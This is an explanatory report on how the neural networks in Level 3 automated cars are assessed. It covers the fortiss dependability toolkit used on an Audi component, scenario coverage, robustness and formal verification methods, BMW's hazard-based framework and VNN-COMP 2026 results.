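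They could mark the path instead, but there is seldom only one correct path. Braking behind the pallet and moving into a free lane may both be safe. A safe path on a test image also doesn't prove that the network detected the pallet, because the network may have just followed the car in front when it swerved.

Updates are also harder to assess for an end-to-end network. In ISCaP, a new version of the detector changes the measured miss rates, and the developer can recalculate the rest of the argument from them. Retraining an end-to-end network can change how the car follows, brakes and steers at once, so driving tests of the old version are weak evidence for the new one.

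Some developers also want to use large language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. One of its two main concerns is latency, the time a model takes to respond. A car at 130 km/h travels another 18 metres for every half second of delay.

Proponents of end-to-end driving reply that the object list was itself a weakness. A detector with no category for pallets may pass nothing to the planner, while a network that learns the whole task can react to an odd shape without naming it. This is a good argument that such a car could drive better, and it may be right. But a safety case needs evidence that the car does drive safely, and the argument doesn't make that evidence easier to get.

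They also argue that developers should test whether the car crashes, because that is what matters. ISO/TS 5083 allows for this with its example on collision rates. But serious crashes are rare, so the tests have to cover enormous distances or use simulated images that resemble real ones closely enough.

Another answer is to have the network also output a list of the objects it has detected. This helps engineers find errors, but the car's path may not depend on the list. The network could list the pallet and still plan a path over it, or omit the pallet and plan a path around it. Meeting a requirement on the list is useful evidence only if the developer can show that the path depends on the list.

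The most convincing proposal is to run a separate obstacle check alongside the end-to-end network and let it block any path that leads into an object. Borg and colleagues recommend this design, a "safety cage", for deep networks in general. Engineers can mark the check's output right or wrong, so they can apply ISCaP to the check. However, a check that can recognise a flat pallet at 150 metres through spray, without also braking for shadows, will probably need a trained network of its own.

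Direct perception avoids part of the difficulty because its output is a waypoint, and engineers can at least require the waypoint to stay within certain limits, such as inside the lane. Researchers working with Audi tried to verify such requirements.

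## How were the neural networks for Audi's highway driving assessed?

The fullest public account comes from fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute in Munich. Three of its researchers, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), presented the nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolkit for gathering evidence that a neural network is fit for safety-critical use. They state in *nn-dependability-kit* that a proprietary version was used on a Level 3 component that Audi had developed for highway manoeuvres.

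This statement appears twice in the paper, with different wording. According to the abstract, the toolkit helped to "improve the quality" of the component, but according to the body, it helped to "understand the quality". Showing an improvement would require measurements from before and after the toolkit was used, and the paper contains neither.

The paper explains the methods with three public examples rather than with Audi's component: photographs of a motorway, a network for adaptive cruise control and a classifier for traffic signs. None of the figures in these examples is a result for Audi's component.

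### The safety argument

The researchers set out their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a claim is broken into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The top claim is that the network functions correctly. The researchers assume that the hardware and conventional software have no faults, so the argument addresses the remaining errors, which ISO 26262 does not cover. They then go through the phases of the network's life.

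| Phase | What the developer has to show | Evidence from the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct and the data cover the operating conditions | Scenario coverage, with proposals for missing images |
| Training and validation | The network is accurate in each condition and relies on the right part of the image | Accuracy by condition, heatmap measures |
| Testing | The network tolerates disturbed images and obeys stated rules | Perturbation loss, formal verification |
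| Operation | Each decision resembles cases from training | Runtime monitor |

The researchers warn that the diagram may be incomplete. They also set no pass mark for any of the measures, so a developer could fill in every row and still not know whether the network was good enough.

### Which images are missing?

A test car that drives the same commute every day collects many kilometres of nearly identical images. The toolkit therefore measures how varied the data are. Engineers choose categories of driving conditions and label every image with one value from each. The motorway example has five:

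- weather: cloudy, rainy or sunny
- time: day or night
- the car's lane: inner or outer
- road: straight, left bend or right bend
- surface: dry or wet

These allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The researchers took six photographs of one spot on the A9 near Munich, each with a different combination, which covered 8.3% of the total.

Collecting all 72 combinations would be easy enough, but every new category multiplies the total. The researchers expect real projects to reach 40 categories, which would give 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations even if each category had only two values.

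The toolkit lowers the target to pairs. For any two categories, the data must contain every pair of values at least once, such as rain with a left bend or night with a wet road. Weather and time give 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, weather and road give 3 × 3 = 9, and so on. The ten possible choices of two categories give

6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 57 pairs

Each image has five values and therefore covers ten pairs at once. The six photographs cover 32 of the 57, or 56%.

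The toolkit then calculates which image to collect next. A solver searches for the combination of values, one from each category, that contains the most pairs missing from the data. In the example, it proposes a cloudy night, the inner lane, a right bend and a dry road. Seven of the ten pairs in that image are new, so coverage would rise to 39 of 57 pairs, or 68%. Engineers can exclude impossible pairs, but the 57 still include sunshine at night, so real photographs could cover at most 56.

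Pairs remain manageable because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of categories, while the number of full combinations grows exponentially. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018), the source of this measure, gives an example with 20 categories of three values each. These produce 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs. For triples, the paper prints 10,260, but its formula gives 1,140 × 27 = 30,780, which is still a number of images a carmaker could collect.

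### What pair coverage misses

Full pair coverage requires few images. In the motorway example, nine are enough, one for each combination of weather and bend, with the other values distributed so that every pair appears.

Nine images can even be enough to show every combination of any two of 40 yes/no conditions. This works if each condition is present in exactly four images, always including the first, and no two conditions have the same four. Any two conditions then occur together in the first image, and each also occurs somewhere without the other. Together, the two conditions appear in at most seven images, so at least two images show neither. Nine images allow 56 different sets of four that include the first image, more than the 40 required.

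A test set of nine photographs could score 100%, but passing a test on so few images would not be a good reason to trust a motorway network. A low score is useful because it reveals a gap in the data, but a high score is weak evidence that the data are sufficient. In the researchers' demonstration, for a network that detects the car in front, five existing images and six synthetic ones covered every possible pair of six categories. The researchers did not report how well the network performed on these 11 images.

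Engineers can require more images of important conditions by giving those conditions a weight. If rain and night each have a weight of three, the data must include nine images of rain at night. But the engineers choose these weights without deriving them from a tolerable failure rate.

Combinations of three conditions can also be missing. The motorway example has 134 such combinations, and nine images cover at most 90 of them. The data could include wet roads at night, wet bends, and bends at night, but no wet bends at night.

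How much this matters depends on whether some conditions do harm only in combination. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes BMW's approach to its Level 3 system, illustrates the problem with artificial test results. In its example, a sensor has to detect a car that stands partly in the lane. The car's angle has a large effect on the detection distance at high speed and none at low speed. This effect did not show up in 100 tests that changed one factor at a time, but it did in 96 tests that used every combination of factors.

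Pair coverage would at least put an angled car at high speed into the data, but it could miss an effect that also needed rain. Werling and colleagues cite a principle from experimental design that most effects come from single factors and simple interactions. This is a reasonable argument for stopping at pairs or triples. But the principle describes what usually drives a system's output, and a Level 3 car also has to handle the unusual combinations that make a detector fail.

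The most serious gap is that none of the five categories includes objects on the road, so a data set with no pallets can reach full coverage.

### Which part of the image counts

In the training phase, the toolkit breaks accuracy down by driving condition, so that poor results at night are visible even when daylight results are good. It also tests which parts of an image the network relies on, using two measures from *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018).

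To calculate interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity, a program covers one small patch of the image at a time and records the network's confidence that the object is in the image. A spot is "hot" if covering it pushes the confidence below a chosen threshold. Interpretation precision is the share of hot pixels that lie on the object. Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object's pixels that are hot.

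In an illustration with a pedestrian of 30 pixels, nine pixels are hot, meaning decisive, and five of those lie on the body, all on the head. The precision is 5/9, so almost half of the hot pixels are in the surroundings. The sensitivity is 5/30, which suggests that the network would still recognise the person if something hid most parts of the body one at a time.

In a real street photograph, the network recognised a red car mainly from the car itself, but many of the pixels it relied on to recognise a person in front of the car were outside the person's body. A network like this may have learned where people usually stand. If so, it could miss someone who climbs out of a broken-down car on a motorway, where the surroundings look quite different.

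The same paper proposes penalising mistakes according to how dangerous they are, with the highest penalty for classifying a pedestrian as background. It shows the size of each penalty with plus signs rather than numbers. The researchers describe a complete, validated set of measures as their ultimate goal, so in 2018 they had not shown that better scores lead to safer driving.

### Noise on a traffic sign

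In the testing phase, the toolkit alters images in known ways and measures the perturbation loss, which is how much confidence the network loses in its original answer.

The demonstration used a network trained on a public collection of German traffic signs. The network identified a sign marking the end of a no-overtaking zone with 100% confidence. The researchers then added Gaussian noise, which changes the brightness of each pixel by a small random amount. The network's confidence in the correct sign fell to 16.6%, and it chose a different sign.

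The toolkit applies seven such alterations to the whole data set and reports the average and the largest loss for each. Haze and fog had almost no effect on this network. It did worse with artificial snow and with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error.

An earlier version of the measure is stricter, because it counts only the most harmful alteration for each image. If h(x) is the confidence for image x and T₁ to T_N are the alterations, the score is the average over all test images of

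min [h(T₁(x)), …, h(T_N(x))] − h(x)

In one example, the attack lowers the confidence for a car from 0.91 to 0.69, so that image contributes −0.22.

These results help a developer decide what to train next. They are harder to use in a safety case, because they don't show how often a camera on the road produces such noise. Snow added to an image by software also leaves out much of what real snow does, such as hiding lane markings or sticking to the lens. A small average drop in confidence can also hide a few images on which confidence fell to zero.

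### The empty slot

The testing phase also includes formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network obeys a rule for every input in a defined set. The example is a network that chooses which vehicle the cruise control should follow.

The selection network is the last of three modules. One of the other two finds vehicles in the camera image and draws a box around each, and the other finds the boundaries of the car's own lane. The selection network receives both results and outputs either the number of a box or "no target vehicle". It always has the same number of input slots, ten in the example. If the camera shows eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network must not select them. If it did, the cruise control would follow a vehicle that doesn't exist.

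To check this, an engineer specifies the permitted range of every input, the condition that slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the forbidden result that the network selects 9 or 10. The verifier then searches for an input that meets all of these conditions. If it shows that none exists, the network can never make this mistake within the permitted range, which a test with a million traffic scenes could not establish. The paper shows the command that starts the search but does not report the outcome.

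The rule is easy to prove partly because it is easy to specify. An engineer could enforce it with a line of ordinary code that rejects any empty slot. The dangerous errors are harder to specify. The network might select a car in the next lane while a slower one is directly ahead, or the camera module might not draw a box around the slower car at all.

Once the car is on the road, no labels are available to check the network's outputs against. For this last phase, the toolkit includes a monitor that warns when the network's internal activity is unlike any recorded during training.

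### What is missing about Audi's component

The paper does not identify the Level 3 component, which could be a detector, a planner or something in between. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network from Audi that computes the car's next waypoint, and earlier work from the same group covers a motion predictor for highways, but neither is named as the Level 3 component.

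The paper also does not disclose how often the component failed, what share of the operating conditions its data covered, or what scores Audi required, so outsiders cannot check the statement that the toolkit improved the component. Confidentiality may explain these omissions, since Audi supported the work through a joint project called "Audi Verifiable AI".

Showing that a network has improved is also much weaker than showing that it is safe enough to certify. For example, a network that missed 5% of stopped cars and now misses 4% has improved, but it may still be far too dangerous for a driver who is reading. To certify it, someone would have to compare the miss rate with a limit and defend that limit. The papers mention no approval of the component, and no customer has used it for Level 3 driving in the Audi A8 because Audi never activated Level 3 in that car.

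### Road tunnels

fortiss later applied the toolkit outside the car. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, describe a system from the Turkish company ISSD that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles with fixed cameras in road tunnels.

The team used only part of the safety argument. It left out scenario coverage because conditions in a tunnel hardly change, formal verification because nobody understood the network's internal features well enough to state rules about them, and runtime monitoring because human operators check the alarms.

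The developers measured perturbation loss and found that noise reduced the network's confidence by 95% on average, so they retrained it on deliberately disturbed images. This produced two networks, one more robust to weather and the other more robust to electronic noise from the cameras. They chose the second because snow and haze affect only the cameras near the tunnel entrances. The finished system performed better than its predecessor in a working tunnel, though the paper gives no miss rate.

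A parallel project on photographs of the retina shows why a network's confidence should be treated with caution. The network classified some images with at least 92% confidence even though the toolkit flagged them as unlike anything in the training data.

### How BMW assessed its Level 3 system

The BMW framework is the most useful comparison with the Audi work because it belongs to a named product that received approval, the Personal Pilot L3. Werling and colleagues, from BMW, the Technical University of Munich and two engineering firms, warn that their examples sacrifice realism, especially in the numbers, so the figures illustrate the method rather than describe the car.

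fortiss starts with the network, whereas BMW starts with a hazard. In one example, the car ahead steers round a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. An automated car that fails to react will hit it. Suppose this situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, one such collision in ten is fatal, and the limit for this hazard is one fatal crash in a billion hours. The permitted probability p of failing to react then follows from

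0.02 × p × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour, so p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

This allows one failure in two million encounters. To demonstrate that rate directly, BMW would have to stage about two million encounters on a test track without a failure.

The example design avoids this by using three separate channels, for radar, camera and lidar. Each has its own neural network, trained on an independent data set. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels signal for one, so a single channel can miss the vehicle, or report one that isn't there, without affecting the car.

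Suppose the channels miss the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 runs on the track. To allow for chance, the method adds one failure and two runs to each count, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same vehicle is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 faultless runs to support the same estimate, which is still 22 times the permitted value. About 2,450 runs without a miss in any channel would be enough to bring the estimate down to that value, and that many runs is practical on a test track.

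Nearly all of that saving depends on the channels failing independently. If some shared cause blinds two channels in one encounter in 100,000, that alone exceeds the limit twentyfold, and 2,450 runs would almost certainly not reveal it. Werling and colleagues give a plausible example, which is that radar and lidar can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background. They propose identifying such causes and including them in the model. This deals with the causes engineers have thought of, but they may overlook others, such as three independently collected data sets all lacking pallets.

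BMW's method also weights its tests differently. Pair coverage weights every pair equally by default. In the BMW example, engineers draw track runs at random from a model of real encounters recorded by customers' cars, so common speeds and angles appear more often. This lets them estimate a failure rate for actual traffic, which pair coverage cannot provide. Rare conditions get fewer runs, however, so the two approaches would complement each other.

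Finally, the engineers simulate 100,000 encounters, including late detections and braking errors, and compare the predicted injuries with a limit. The example design exceeds the limit. It would cause about 1.1 accidents with severe or fatal injuries per million hours in this one situation, over seven times the rate assumed for human drivers in all situations combined. Most of the risk comes from the car's own speed, so the engineers cap how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane, setting the cap so that the total risk meets the target. The published fortiss work contains no limit that a result could exceed, so it could not have forced such a change.

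The real system had an additional channel that combined data from all the sensors and did the normal driving. If at least two of the separate sensor channels detected a safety rule violation, the car switched to a safe fallback path. This design resembles the safety cage that Borg and colleagues recommend, but its cage also contains trained networks.

BMW has not published the miss rates of these networks. The paper, whose lead author is a BMW engineer, reports that monitoring of customers' cars showed the system operating as expected, again without figures. It describes convincingly how to assess a learned component, but outsiders can't use it to judge how well BMW's networks performed.

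### Certificates for companies

Other recent assessments mostly concern a company's processes. In 2025 the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar certified the Chinese carmaker Geely under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes an extensive independent audit with several assessments, and AutoTechInsight's *Geely Auto secures AI safety certification under ISO/PAS 8800 from SGS-TÜV Saar* gives the certificate's scope as "AI safety process compliance".

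In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under the specification, which covered the management processes at the development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car group. Sound processes make developers more likely to notice a gap in their data. But the certificate does not establish that any particular network detects a stopped car reliably, and the specification sets no numerical requirement for that reliability.

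More detailed safety cases exist for simpler functions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, which assists a driver who is still watching the road. No carmaker or supplier appears to have published both the measured failure rate of a trained network for Level 3 highway driving and the limit that rate had to meet.

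## Can a mathematical proof rule out a dangerous output?

Formal verification can rule out a dangerous output completely because, unlike a test, it covers every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. Engineers first have to define the inputs and the dangerous output in numbers. They can do this for a network whose inputs are positions and speeds, but it is much harder for one that uses camera images. No published proof appears to show that a network will detect every stopped car on a motorway, let alone every pallet.

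### Turning a neuron into constraints

A ReLU unit turns negative sums into zero. Without that kink at zero, a simple ReLU network would be a set of linear equations.

A variable that can only be 0 or 1 takes care of the kink. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a unit and y the unit's output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace y = max(0, z) with four constraints and a binary variable a:

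y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, and since y must also be at least z, y equals z. If a is 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y is zero. A whole network written this way is a mixed-integer linear problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest can take any value.

An invented network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and one unit, y = max(0, x). Its output is a suggested leftward speed of v = y − 0.5x metres per second, and the safety rule is that v must stay below 0.6. To check the rule, an engineer adds the forbidden result, v ≥ 0.6, to the constraints and uses a solver to look for an x that satisfies them all. When the unit is on (a = 1), v is 0.5x, so x would have to be at least 1.2. When it is off (a = 0), v is −0.5x, so x would have to be −1.2 or less. Both are outside the permitted range, so no input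 breaks the rule. If the limit were 0.4, the solver would return an input such as x = 0.9, and the engineer could confirm the violation by running the network on it.

Even a small network has far too many combinations of zeros and ones to try them all, so the solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This loosened problem is easy to solve, but it allows some outputs that the real network cannot produce. If it contains no violation, the solver can discard all the combinations at once. Otherwise, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the procedure for each half. This method is called branch and bound.

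How well it works depends heavily on l and u. With the correct range of −1 to 1, the loosened version of the example has a maximum of 0.5, and the solver finishes without splitting. With an unnecessarily wide range of −10 to 10, the loosened maximum is 5, so the solver has to split. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) therefore first passes the input ranges through the network layer by layer to find a narrow range for each unit. Its constraints use one large constant M in place of −l and u, which is called the big-M encoding. This encoding remains popular because it is simple, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026).

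A unit whose sum cannot change sign needs no binary variable, and a smaller set of inputs leaves more units like this. Tjeng and colleagues could verify image networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units because they allowed each pixel of a small picture to change only slightly. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, a check took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 58 seconds when they calculated the range of each sum as if the picture could be anything.

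### A motion predictor with a car on its left

In their 2017 paper questioning code coverage, Cheng and colleagues also apply this encoding to highway driving. The network in their case study predicts motion from 84 numbers rather than from images. These numbers describe the car's own recent speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible actions, each consisting of a sideways speed and a forward acceleration.

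The safety rule is that the network must not suggest a large leftward speed when there is a vehicle on the left. Specifically, the mean of the distribution must stay below a threshold, which the paper does not specify. The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of the forbidden behaviour. They then trained networks of several sizes on the same data and used a solver to search for the highest leftward speed each could suggest with a vehicle on the left.

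| Layers × units per layer | Highest leftward speed | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 × 60 | Not found | Timed out |
| 4 × 60, checking a limit of 3 m/s only | Proved to stay within 3 m/s | 11,060 s |

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Moving sideways at 0.47 m/s, it reaches the lane marking in two seconds, which leaves some time to correct the mistake, but at 2.11 m/s it takes less than half a second. The 4 × 20 and 4 × 25 networks differ by only 20 units and learned from the same examples, so clean training data did not guarantee safe behaviour. An ordinary test could easily have missed the difference, because the worst input may be a rare combination of the 84 numbers.

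The input that produces the maximum of 2.11 m/s may be a combination that never occurs in traffic, so the figure doesn't show that the network would swerve on a real road. A low maximum is stronger evidence, because it covers realistic inputs as well as unrealistic ones.

The proof for the largest network is correct but of little use, because at 3 m/s the car would reach the lane marking in a third of a second. The proof took about three hours on a 12-core machine, although the network has only 240 units.

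The proofs also take the 84 numbers as given, so they offer no protection if perception overlooks the car on the left.

### How do you say "the road bends right" in pixels?

Two years later, Cheng and colleagues tried to verify a network that does process images. Audi had developed it as a backup that runs alongside the car's main system. It uses direct perception to compute the next waypoint and the direction the car should point. The researchers wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

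The second half of that rule is a condition on the image that nobody can write as constraints on pixels. Without that condition, the solver can choose any image, and it always finds one that produces the forbidden output, such as a picture without any texture. Experts reject such images because no camera on a road would record them.

The researchers trained a second, small network to recognise the condition. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the small network learns to reproduce these labels from the neuron values in one of the last layers of Audi's network instead of from the camera. The outputs of both networks then depend on the same values. The solver looks for values at which the small network outputs "bends right" and Audi's network steers far left.

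This leaves only the last few layers, those after the shared layer, to analyse, although most of the computation takes place in the earlier ones. Every image produces some set of values in the shared layer, so if no set of values there leads to the forbidden combination, no image can either.

However, "no set of values" is too strict a requirement, because the solver would again find combinations that no real image produces. The researchers therefore limited the search to the range that each neuron had covered on the training images. If a neuron's values there ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the solver considered only that interval. These limits were often still too loose. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 1 and always stay within 0.1 of each other, but separate intervals would allow one to be 0 and the other 1. In some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest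 difference between neighbouring neurons.

The result is an assume-guarantee proof, which guarantees the output only if neuron values on the road stay within the range seen in training. A monitor has to check this assumption while the car drives, and when a value falls outside the range, the proof doesn't apply to that image. The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The paper doesn't report how often the assumption fails on the A9, and it is an open question how often it would fail on another motorway.

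### The error term γ

The proof has another gap, which the monitor doesn't cover. The proof applies only to images that the small network recognises as a right bend. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the small network fails to recognise it. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that Audi's network behaved safely on any training images that the small network got wrong. The opposite mistake, detecting a right bend where there is none, is harmless because it only gives the solver more cases to check.

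Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of images show a right bend and the small network misses one in 100 of those. Then γ is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.98%. The proof still doesn't cover one right-bend image in 100. At ten images a second, this comes to about seven images an hour, and they might well all come from the same bend.

γ can be misleading when the condition is rare. If the small network never recognised a right bend, the solver would find no violation because it would have no cases to check. Yet γ would be 0.02, and the guarantee would appear to hold with a probability of 98%. A safety case should therefore state both γ and the share of right bends that the small network misses. Both figures have to come from tests on labelled images, so this part of the argument is statistical.

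### What the researchers proved for Audi

Under these assumptions, the researchers proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend.

The missing proof would rule out continuing straight on a bend. A network that has misjudged a bend seems much more likely to make this mistake than to turn sharply the wrong way. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that continues straight at 130 km/h drifts 0.9 metres in about 1.2 seconds, enough to reach the lane marking.

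A failed proof does not establish that the network makes the mistake, because the solver may have found neuron values that lie within the permitted range but that no image produces. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the proof failed mainly because of a limitation of the network itself. Either way, a developer could not use the rule in a safety case.

They had even less success with traffic in the neighbouring lanes. A small network trained to recognise it from the late layers did little better than chance. According to the researchers, a network discards information on the way to its output if the output doesn't depend on it. This may be harmless for a waypoint that follows the lane, but it means that the rule from the motion predictor study, no large leftward movement with a car on the left, could not even be stated for Audi's network in this way. Reading the values from an earlier layer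 might recover the information, but it would give the solver a larger problem.

The paper does not report the size of Audi's network or the solver times. It shows a sensible way to state a rule about images and reports one weak rule that held.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which tools try to prove or refute stated properties within a time limit. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 tasks, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

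α,β-CROWN still uses branch and bound, but it relies mainly on bound propagation, which runs fast on graphics processors. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these limits through the layers until it has limits for the output. If the limits rule out the forbidden result, the proof is complete. If they are too wide, the tool splits the problem and tries again.

These are its results on some of the image tasks:

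| Network | Image size in pixels | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 5 min |
| VGG16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 20 min |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 8 min |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 32 × 32 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 100 s |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 100 s |

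VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so a network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. Some of its verification tasks, though, allowed only a single pixel to change. The object detector is a cut-down version of a well-known design, and its images are far smaller than a car camera's. If their 52 rows of pixels covered a vertical view of 40 degrees, a pallet 100 metres away would be about a tenth of a row high.

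No tool proved any property of the three traffic sign classifiers, which correctly recognised between 82% and 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. For each classifier, the verification tool α,β-CROWN found small changes to the pixels that made the classifier label a sign differently.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks in the competition, while the competition's winner proved 123. ACT's result is probably less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's organisers had removed nearly all tasks with a known counterexample. The remaining tasks were unlikely to reveal whether a tool had wrongly claimed a proof. ACT returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

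Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a carmaker would need to show that the proof holds for the network as it runs on the car's chip. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that separate software can check, which would remove much of the need to trust the verifier.

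The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks without an incorrect answer. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If two people can build a competitive verifier that quickly, the harder problem for carmakers is deciding what it should prove.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Most of the image tasks concern local robustness. Tjeng and colleagues define it for an image x with a known correct label. The network is robust at x if it gives that label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than a small amount ε:

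|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness. Each of an image's 3,072 values can go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same. A proof covers all the resulting images, which look identical to a person and number up to 3³⁰⁷², a figure with nearly 1,500 digits.

Two photographs of the same pallet, taken a tenth of a second apart from a moving car, usually differ by much more than the small pixel changes a robustness proof allows, so a proof about one does not cover the other. A developer could prove robustness for 10,000 stored images of pallets and still have no guarantee for a new image of a wet, backlit pallet. The definition of robustness cannot be applied to that image in advance because nobody has labelled it.

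Making ε larger doesn't solve the problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a set large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also contains images that no camera could record. The verifier would find violations among those, just as it did when Cheng and colleagues allowed every possible image.

Robustness proofs can rule out errors caused by some deliberate attacks and some sensor noise, and counterexamples found in the attempt show developers where a network is fragile. But a proof supports driving safety only if the inputs it covers resemble what happens on a road and the output it constrains affects where the car goes.

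One group of tasks in the competition comes closer to this. A generator network produces small camera images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true value, which is a real perception requirement. α,β-CROWN proved that this requirement holds in eight of 21 tasks and refuted it in 12. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce.

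### Steering through fog that nobody drove in

Ghalan and colleagues verified small networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. For each position on a route, the simulator produced a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The researchers then mixed the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

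The verifier has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of independent pixels. It calculates how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image, for every value of s at once.

To turn this into a statement about the car, the researchers started from the space in the lane. A car 2.16 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane can drift 0.67 metres before it crosses the marking. At speed v, with wheelbase L, a constant steering error Δδ (in radians) moves the car sideways by

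v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds. At 20 mph and with T set to 1.85 seconds, the largest tolerable error is about 0.8 degrees. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so by the same formula a car at 130 km/h could afford only about a sixteenth of that.

On the simulated highway, the calculation was correct for all six combinations of network and bad condition. It accepted the four in which the car stayed in its lane and rejected the two in which the car left it. Each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor. On a second road with tighter bends, it rejected two combinations in which the car had stayed in its lane. It did so because it allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary freely from one position to the next, which had not happened in any test drive.

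Ghalan and colleagues focus mainly on a network trained only in clear conditions. On the second road, its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed a test of those conditions alone. Its worst errors exceeded the tolerance and came at intermediate strengths, and the researchers conclude that the network failed in conditions between the test cases.

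Their own test drives make this hard to accept. The car left its lane on every attempt in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, even though the calculated error in those conditions was within the tolerance. The calculation gave the right verdict, but apparently for the wrong reason. One possible explanation is that it averages the steering error over the whole route, so a leftward error on one stretch can cancel a rightward error on another. It also uses images from recorded positions, whereas the camera on a car that has started to drift is in a different position. An acceptable result therefore doesn't prove that the car will stay in its lane.

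Mixing images also has limits. An equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one is not quite the same as an image of light fog, and the researchers had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it differently each time. Still, verifying a network's output across these blends is a much better test than verifying that one step of brightness doesn't change a label. The networks only steered, so the study doesn't address whether they could detect an obstacle.

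### From the network to the whole car

A proof about driving has to follow the car through time, because each steering command changes what the sensors detect next. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this for a one-tenth-scale model racing car that steers along a corridor by lidar. They wanted to prove that it stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. The verification tool could handle networks of about 250 units and about 40 lidar rays, while the car's real scanner produces 1,081.

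The verified networks then drove the real car. With all reflective surfaces in the corridor covered, about 90% of the runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often. The proofs were still valid, but they relied on the assumption that every lidar ray returns the correct distance, and reflections made some of the measured distances wrong. On a motorway, wet roads and spray could break the same assumption.

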